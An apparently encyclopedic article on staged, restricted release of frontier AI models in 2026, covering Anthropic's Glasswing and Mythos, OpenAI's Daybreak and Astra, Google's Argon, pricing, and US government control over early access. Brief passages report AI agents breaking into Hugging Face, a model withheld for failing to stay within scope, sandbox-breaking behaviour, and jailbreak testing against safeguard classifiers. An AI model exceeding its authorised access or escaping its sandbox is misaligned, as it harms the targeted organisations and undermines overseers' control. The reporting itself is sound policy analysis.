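# Staged restricted access to frontier AI models and its effect on the incentive to build them

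## What is staged restricted access to an AI model?

Staged restricted access is a way of releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model in which the developer first lets a small group of selected organisations use it and may open it to other customers later. Most models released this way are large language models, which are programs that learn to read and write text and computer code by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, as they process very large amounts of text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

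In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both began withholding some of their strongest models from the general public. Their main worry was that a model good enough at writing software is also good at breaking into it. But these companies pay to build a model before they sell access to it, so limiting who may use it also limits the income that pays for the next one.

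### The steps from internal use to open weights

A model does not have to go through every stage of access, and some never get past the first, internal use, in which only the developer's staff work with the model. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship, at that stage in September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company thought the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

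The next stage is pre-release government access, in which a state body tests the model before other outsiders use it. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for these tests. Under the order, a model that the government judges to have advanced cyber capabilities is a covered frontier model. GPT-5.6 Sol is an early example of government involvement at this stage. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, that OpenAI released the model that June only to customers the Trump administration had approved, and described the arrangement as a temporary testing period. The government's review and the first customers' use therefore happened at the same time, which makes this stage hard to separate from the one after it.

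That next step is the restricted preview, the opening stage of a staged release, in which only trusted organisations chosen by the developer, the government or both may use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme for securing widely used software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic did not plan to sell that model to everyone, but it hoped to sell others of the same class once it had better safeguards, so a preview can end in the general release of a successor.

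A restricted tier is a version of a model, usually with fewer safeguards, that only vetted users can access. It can look much like a preview from outside, but it has no set date for general release. Security teams and life scientists can apply for such a version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's equivalent is GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI offers it to customers of Daybreak Red, an access tier for authorised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points).

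A model reaches general release when any paying customer can use it. Claude Fable 5 did so on 9 June 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune). The model still runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send it requests over the internet rather than receiving a copy. They often do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within days of its release to comply with a government directive.

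None of that is possible with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives as examples Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, and users may be able to remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

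### Delay, blocked functions and unblocked versions

"Restricting" a model can mean quite different things, and it is worth keeping them apart because they have different effects on sales.

A developer can delay the whole model for customers outside a chosen group. GPT-5.6 Sol was first released this way. Until the delay ends, those customers cannot use the model even for office work and programming that raise no concern. The developer gives up the revenue they would have brought in during that time, although it may recover some later if they wait.

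Alternatively, a developer can release the model to everyone on the first day with some functions blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* explains that on some sensitive topics the customer receives an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, at the time Anthropic's next most capable model, instead of one from Fable 5. The company can still charge for everything else. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic lists a score of 74.6% for Fable 5.2, a later version with the blocks, and 75.3% for the version without them. It attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards were triggered. This suggests that ordinary users lose little, but it is only one test, and Anthropic published the scores for its own product. In cybersecurity, where the blocks should matter most, the company gives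 a score only for the unblocked version.

The remaining case is Claude Mythos 5, the unblocked version for vetted users. Anthropic launched it on the same day as Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas, so Anthropic did not have to train a second model to offer a second product. Anthropic did not promise other customers access to Mythos 5 soon. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company was working on a more standardised programme for vetted users but had no clear timeline.

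Anthropic used all of these methods within a few months. It limited Mythos-class ability to selected partners for 63 days, from 7 April to 9 June 2026. It then widely sold a version with cyber functions blocked, and offered an unblocked version to a small group of customers. By that summer, most of Mythos's abilities other than the cyber functions were widely available.

### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

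OpenAI used staged release in 2019 for GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. On 14 February, it announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). It released the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019), 264 days after the announcement.

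Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with four outside institutions, under non-commercial agreements or through a secure interface, so that they could study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point.

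It is hard to say how much the delay achieved. Students had already replicated GPT-2, and one group had published a similar model. Other organisations had released larger models by November, and OpenAI wrote that it was finishing its original plan partly to give later developers a test case. The staged release also didn't test how a delay affects revenue, because OpenAI was giving the weights away and lost no sales of the model by waiting nine months.

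Staging could also fail outright if the weights leaked. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them 12 days later.

By 2023 and 2024, most discussion of staged release concerned models that customers could reach only through a hosted service, and the term had become vague. *Staged release*, a post on an online forum, listed several possible meanings. A developer could release a weaker version before the full model, admit a small number of users first, or initially leave out some functions, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples). The post was skeptical that any of these did much good. It argued that few releases moved the frontier far, so there was little sudden change to soften, and that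 a developer that tested its models well and monitored their use would have little need for stages. Staging would matter more if developers were bad at testing and monitoring, and according to the post, none yet did everything well. It would also matter more once a fairly small gain in ability could make catastrophic misuse possible.

By Anthropic's account, that second condition was close to being met in April 2026. The company said it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These are a developer's claims about its own model, but outsiders can check some of them, because Anthropic also described particular flaws that the software's maintainers had since fixed.

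Staging also changed form. In 2019 everyone received a small model and waited for the larger ones, whereas in 2026 a few organisations received a very strong model while everyone else waited. Sometimes the government decided who counted as a partner. Businesses were now paying for the models, so each week of waiting cost money.

### What a model costs and when it pays

A developer's largest expense is compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Training is a large cost that the developer pays once for each model, however many customers use it. Serving, which means answering customers' requests, costs a little for each request, so the total rises with use. Revenue also rises with use, because customers commonly pay by the token, a small unit of text or code.

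Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to its IPO prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Training, research and internal use took an estimated $5.93 billion or more of computing. This is an estimate because Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. After serving costs, the company kept about 85 cents of every dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. The 2026 figure probably overstates its profitability somewhat, because customers wanted more computing than Anthropic had, and the shortage may have held down its serving costs.

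A developer recovers the cost of training a model from the revenue left after paying to serve it. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and brings in $500 million a month. If serving takes 15% of revenue, as it did at Anthropic, the developer has $425 million a month left and recovers the training cost in just under five months. (The other figures are invented, and the calculation ignores marketing, salaries and the cloud companies' commission.) If a rival's model then forces the developer to halve its price and usage stays the same, serving still costs $75 million a month, so only $175 million remains and recovery takes more than eleven months. If the price falls to the cost of serving, the developer never recovers the training cost, however many customers it has.

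The effect of restricted access on a developer's sales depends heavily on lead time, the period in which the developer sells a capability that no rival or open-weight model matches. If a developer releases a model in April and nothing equals it until July, its lead time is three months. If a restricted preview takes up April and May, the public can buy the model for only one of those months. A developer may keep some benefit after its lead ends, for example because customers have built their tools around its model. The extra market share or profit from deploying first is called a first-mover advantage.

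A model's lead can end before another model equals it in every respect, because a substitute only has to be good enough for the same task, whoever makes it. A firm that wants summaries of its meetings may be content with last year's model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, defines an adequate substitute by the specific capability in question. For example, a model may be adequate for finding software flaws but useless for deploying the fixes.

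Substitutes for a closed model often arrive as open-weight models. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model of similar ability. Another route is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival might ask Claude a million programming questions and train its own model on the answers, and it may well be a paying customer. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers likely include other laboratories training on its models' responses. A restricted preview makes distillation harder because few people can query the model.

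News reports about these companies often cite a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that sold $1 billion of services in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it sold almost nothing before then. The calculation varies between companies. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews account of Anthropic's method, which multiplies the last 28 days of pay-by-use sales by 13 and adds twelve times the monthly subscription revenue.

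When a company is growing fast, its run rate is much higher than the revenue it has earned. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, while Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its revenue for that year as $4.59 billion. In November 2026, Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) reported a run rate of $81 billion. The company had earned $33 billion in the first nine months of that year.

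## Which frontier models have been released to a limited group first, and on what terms?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a frontier model to a limited group before other customers. All three began with organisations that work on cyber defence. Other customers waited nine weeks for the first model Anthropic released this way and 13 days for Google's. OpenAI planned to make other customers wait only days, but it had already held its model back for several weeks before anyone outside the company could buy it.

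### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on 7 April 2026. It listed twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. It also let more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software use the model on their own code and on open-source code. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their head start was longer than the 63-day preview.

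Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that partners could use the model for free at first, and it expected the credits to cover substantial use throughout the preview. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $125 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Split evenly among roughly 50 partners, the credits would come to about $2 million each.

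The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million. If serving Mythos Preview cost 15% of revenue, as in the rest of Anthropic's business, the full $100 million of credits would have cost about $15 million to serve. This estimate is rough, because the margin on one model can be very different from the average. Computing capacity was also scarce, so the partners' free use may have taken up capacity that Anthropic could have sold.

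In return, partners were to share information and good practice with each other as far as they could. Anthropic committed to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It expected partners to use the model for work such as penetration testing and searching code for flaws. They could access the model through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic separately gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

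On 2 June, Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many came from industries with few members in the first group, including power, water and healthcare, and others were vendors whose code many organisations rely on. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on the code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The Financial Times reported that the new members included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

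Anthropic wanted to give defenders time before attackers had similar tools. In the June announcement, it said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. That forecast is a rough estimate of Anthropic's lead time. If it was right, the 63-day preview took up about 15% to 26% of the period from April until rival models became common. The share would be larger if the first strong rival arrived well before the others.

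### Fable and Mythos

The June announcement also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its new safeguards robust enough for general use.

Anthropic's evidence included a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought universal jailbreaks probably couldn't be ruled out entirely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

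The safeguards in Fable 5 are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. At launch they covered cybersecurity, most questions about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic told users each time. It said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Firms that do security testing or drug research would presumably be blocked far more often.

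Anthropic first offered Mythos 5, without the cyber classifiers, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. It planned another version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry blocks removed and the cyber blocks left in place. A developer with separate classifiers for each subject can sell the same model to different groups of customers and choose which blocks to remove for each.

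Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Vetted customers therefore paid nothing extra for the unblocked version. Customers of either model also had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days to check for misuse, which may have put off businesses with strict rules about confidential data.

Anthropic staged access to Fable 5 because of limited computing capacity as well as safety. It expected demand to be high and hard to predict, and planned to include the model in its ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June. Subscribers would then have to buy usage credits until the company had enough capacity. The government directive that took Fable 5 offline in June also applied to Mythos 5.

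On 21 August, 73 days after launching Mythos 5, Anthropic let Claude Enterprise customers scan their code with the restricted model through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. They cannot prompt Mythos 5 directly, so they cannot ask it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic charged only its usual token rates for the scans. It also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way, and set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security.

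On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its verification programme for security teams, which now has three tiers, and made Project Glasswing part of it. Existing Glasswing members were to move to the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic had picked the partners itself in April, but by October security teams could apply.

The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both at $8 and $40, 68% less than Mythos Preview cost seven months earlier. A faster mode costs twice as much.

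The blocks on the public version have also become narrower. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic reported these figures from three of its own applications, so customers who build on the API may see different results. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

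The benefit to vetted customers is harder to measure. Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper general model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Vetted security teams can also get a version of Opus 5.5 that blocks fewer requests, so for some of them the strongest model may be a fairly small improvement on one they already have.

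### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI gives vetted defenders access through Daybreak, which it introduced in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). In June, it released GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group and started a partner programme (TestingCatalog, *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber*). The government-approved preview of GPT-5.6 Sol began the same month.

By August, Daybreak had two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak Blue customers received GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Daybreak Red customers could also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for checking whether flaws are exploitable and for more advanced research.

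OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* compares the models' responses to a request for a Mac program that would bypass the computer's password store and decrypt Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused it both with its ordinary safeguards and in the Blue version. Blue seems to remove the filters around the model but keep the refusals that OpenAI trained into it.

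Red works differently from Mythos. Anthropic lifts blocks from a model it already sells to the public. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber further on security work, and it describes the successor, GPT-6 Cyber, as better than its flagship at most cyber tasks, even those the flagship does not refuse. The extra training costs OpenAI money, and only a small group of customers can pay for it.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Only some customers in Red, its most trusted tier, could use the model at first, and the rest were due to get access over the coming weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to the whole Red tier, 87 days after Axios had reported its launch.

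The best available source for GPT-6 Cyber's price is TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in an independent software directory, which lists $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. If that price is right, the model costs two and a half times as much as Mythos 5.2. Customers need separate approval in addition to Red access, and their staff must log in through a single company account system with a second proof of identity. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, individual Daybreak users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in, since 1 September.

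Approved companies, including the consulting firm Accenture, can also put the restricted models into their own security products and consulting work, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. This lets OpenAI reach customers it has not vetted individually, much as Anthropic does through Claude Security.

OpenAI says Daybreak includes "thousands" of security professionals and has announced a $1 billion initiative to support those who protect critical infrastructure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The same article cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers find the Blue tier too limited and complain that it puts them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

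### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first delayed GPT-6 Astra, then partially restricted it. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had critical cyber capabilities and would slow its development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for judging dangerous abilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

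OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but to limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of "alpha testers" at first, then extend them to Daybreak Blue customers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the wider rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow over the following days.

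That short wait leaves out most of the delay. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and it held back other parts of Astra's development and release while it improved the safeguards. Astra was not on sale for the 27 days from 7 August to 3 September, so a delay inside the company can cost as much in lost sales as a preview does, or more, because preview partners may pay.

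Ordinary customers also received a more cautious model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. That makes the model less reliable, and perhaps less valuable, for businesses that build products on the API.

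### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It first gave access to a very limited group of testers focused on cyber defence, and planned to expand access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). The first users came through Google's Fairwind programme, which Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes as made up of governments and trusted partners. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets each organisation, lets only approved teams use the model, and bars partners from reselling or sharing their access. In contrast to this resale ban, Anthropic and OpenAI encourage security companies in their partner programmes to build the restricted models into what they sell.

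Google opened Gemini 4 Argon more widely on 13 October (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*). Developers and businesses could now pay for it through the API, and subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans could use it in the Gemini app. People on the free plan still could not use it, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

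Google set an introductory price for Argon of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November, after which both prices double. Engadget reported that at the introductory price, Argon matched Astra's score on a widely used index of AI ability at 60% of the cost per task. At the full price, the same tasks would cost about 20% more than on Astra if Astra's price stayed the same.

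### Prices and waiting times

The table shows the number of days from a model's announcement until any paying customer could use it. The last column lists any blocked version of the same model that the developer released to the public.

| Model | Announced (2026) | First users | Stated reason | Price per million input / output tokens | Days until general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 11 named outside partners and over 40 other organisations; about 150 more from 2 June | Give defenders time before others have similar models | $25 / $125 after the free credits | Never released; Fable 5 followed after 63 days |
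| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Cyber abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards | $10 / $50 | No date; Fable 5 came out the same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September, after a delay announced on 7 August | Alpha testers, including the US government, for advanced cyber functions | First OpenAI model at the Critical cyber level | None given in *Path to Astra* | Rollout began after 2 days; paying customers due within days of that |
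| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Governments and trusted partners in Fairwind | Further testing before wider use | $2 / $10 until 30 November, then $4 / $20 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Some Daybreak Red customers | Can develop exploits; rated Critical | $20 / $100, according to TrustList | No date; the rest of Daybreak Red due within weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Vetted security teams and life scientists; Enterprise customers through Claude Security | Useful for both defence and harm | $8 / $40 | No date; Fable 5.2 came out the same day |

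A security team that had a model read 100 million tokens of code and write 10 million tokens of findings would pay $3,750 with Mythos Preview, $1,500 with Mythos 5, $1,200 with Mythos 5.2 and $3,000 with GPT-6 Cyber. With Argon it would pay $300 at first and $600 later. Each model's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, so the price ratios between models would be the same for any mix of the two. These totals hold only if every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely, since a stronger model may need fewer.

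Restricted models do not always cost more than general ones. Anthropic charges the same for Fable and Mythos, while OpenAI's cyber model appears to cost more than its general GPT-6 models. The price of Mythos-class access fell by more than two thirds while Anthropic was admitting more customers, so preview partners that began paying in the spring paid the highest price so far.

### What the developers have not disclosed

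Most of the organisations with early access are not publicly known. Anthropic named the eleven outside launch partners in its April and June announcements, but not the 40 or more other initial members or the 150 that followed. OpenAI declined to name Astra's alpha testers when Fortune asked. A company without early access may not know whether its competitors have it.

The announcements also leave out most of the financial results. Anthropic published a ceiling for its Glasswing credits, but its announcements do not give the amount partners used, the date they began to pay or the revenue that followed. It is therefore hard to tell whether Anthropic earned anything from the limited release of Mythos Preview. Data on later usage would also help, because if a partner stopped using the model when the credits ran out, that would suggest the partner did not find it worth $125 per million output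 tokens.

The conditions for wider release are vague as well. OpenAI told Fortune it would expand access to Astra's cyber functions once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". Google wanted Argon to be robust enough, and Business Today reported at the restricted launch that Google had given no public release date. Anthropic required Glasswing members to meet security requirements that the June announcement does not list. A customer planning to build a product on one of these models could not have told from these statements when the model would be available to buy.

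The announcements also do not give the number of organisations that applied for vetted access or the share turned down. OpenAI reports "thousands" of Daybreak participants but does not separate Blue from Red, so the figure does not show how many customers can buy the cyber models that OpenAI trained specially for them.

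## How do governments influence who gets a new model first?

Governments first asked for early access to new models so that they could test them. Developers agreed voluntarily and still chose their own customers. In June 2026, the US government began to influence the choice of customers too. President Trump signed an order under which officials and developers would pick early users together. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models it was already selling, and OpenAI released a model only to customers the administration had approved. Testing need not burden a developer much, because it can happen while the company prepares its launch, but government influence over customers affects when and to whom the company can sell.

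### Testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, would test the models for dangerous abilities and suggest improvements to the developer, but it had no power to block a release. Leading companies had already promised the Biden administration that they would share details of their models and follow its testing guidelines, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

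The United Kingdom set up a testing institute in 2023, which also relied on developers' consent. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute also tested Fable 5's safeguards in 2026, but Anthropic still decided when to launch the model and who could buy it.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early models with the American office, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *AI Federal Framework*, an anonymous online tracker, every major laboratory (presumably every major American one) was then taking part. A developer may gain from these tests if they reassure business customers, and it loses few sales if the testers finish before the planned launch date.

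### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 after rejecting a stricter draft in May. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. The website Tech Jack Solutions repeats reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for the 14-day limit, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied Trump directly against the draft. The White House has not confirmed either claim. Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, now sits on his technology advisory council.

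The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review process. They were to write a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a covered frontier model. The director must consult other officials but does not need their agreement. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this puts an intelligence agency in charge of the decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the testing centre.

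A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model. If the NSA director designates the model, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, aiming to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore cover only the time before the partner stage, not the whole delay between a finished model and its public launch. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the government getting access first, followed by a narrow release to partners instead of an immediate broad one. The order sets no limit on how long that narrow release can last, no deadline for the NSA director's decision, and no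 minimum or maximum number of partners. It also has no rule for what happens if the developer and the officials disagree about a partner, and it does not mention general release.

The missing limit could matter as much as whether government access lasts 14, 30 or 90 days. To each of those lengths, the table below adds a partner stage of either 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 63 days, as with Mythos Preview. The percentages show how much of a six-month lead the combined delay would use up if the lead started on the day the model was ready.

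| Government access | With a 13-day partner stage | With a 63-day partner stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (wanted by some in industry) | 27 days, 15% of the lead | 77 days, 42% |
| 30 days (signed order) | 43 days, 23% | 93 days, 51% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 103 days, 56% | 153 days, 84% |

Cutting the government's access from 90 days to 30 saved developers up to 60 days. A partner stage as long as Anthropic's would use up all of that time. A developer would lose less if it needed some of the time anyway to finish its safeguards, or if partners paid for their access.

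The order does not require any developer to take part. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. But this covers only section 3, and the order's general provisions preserve any authority agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the partner stage has gone on too long could not sue under it, and neither could a company left off the list of partners.

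The government can also use its influence to widen access. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Many of these have small budgets and few security staff, so they would be unattractive to a developer choosing partners on commercial grounds.

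### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department required the company to suspend worldwide access to both models within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). The non-profit sent these requests for government records to four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The department relied on its export-control authority, which lets it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Protect Democracy calls this use of the authority novel and cites Alan Rozenshtein's legal commentary *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

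Anthropic switched off both models. The department then restored access in steps, and early on allowed only some users back onto Mythos 5. By 21 August, Anthropic could offer its Claude Enterprise customers code scans with Mythos 5.

The directive was consistent with the order's text. The order disclaims any power to make developers get permission before a release, but the Commerce Department acted after the release and under a different law. Still, the directive probably made the voluntary framework harder to refuse, because a developer that had just seen the government shut down a rival's model might hand over its own early in the hope of avoiding the same treatment. The order offers no such protection, so a developer could give the government its 30 days, agree on a list of partners, and still receive an export-control directive after launch.

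Ninety minutes is also very little notice for customers. A business that has built a product on one model would need a backup supplier, and may pay less for a model that could be withdrawn so quickly. This affects the developer's income even if the government never issues another directive, as long as customers think it might.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, and to the public on 9 July. That 13-day preview was about a fifth as long as the Mythos preview, which Anthropic ran on its own terms. The comparison is weak evidence of which approach gets a model to ordinary customers faster, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, never meant to sell Mythos Preview to everyone.

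The government was approving customers before it had finished the framework for choosing them, which was not due until August. The arrangement also seems to have gone further than the order, because approval lets officials reject a customer. Under the order, developers "collaborate" with the government to select partners, which could mean as little as discussing a list.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it should not become a "long-term default". It had a commercial reason to say so. Thirteen days is about 7% of a six-month lead, and a company can probably absorb that loss once. But if every new model needed approval, OpenAI would have to plan launches and data-centre capacity around decisions it did not control.

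### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August and went through it with company staff at the White House on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the meeting, and that those who attended agreed to the arrangement. The White House did not publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who were at the meetings or heard about them.

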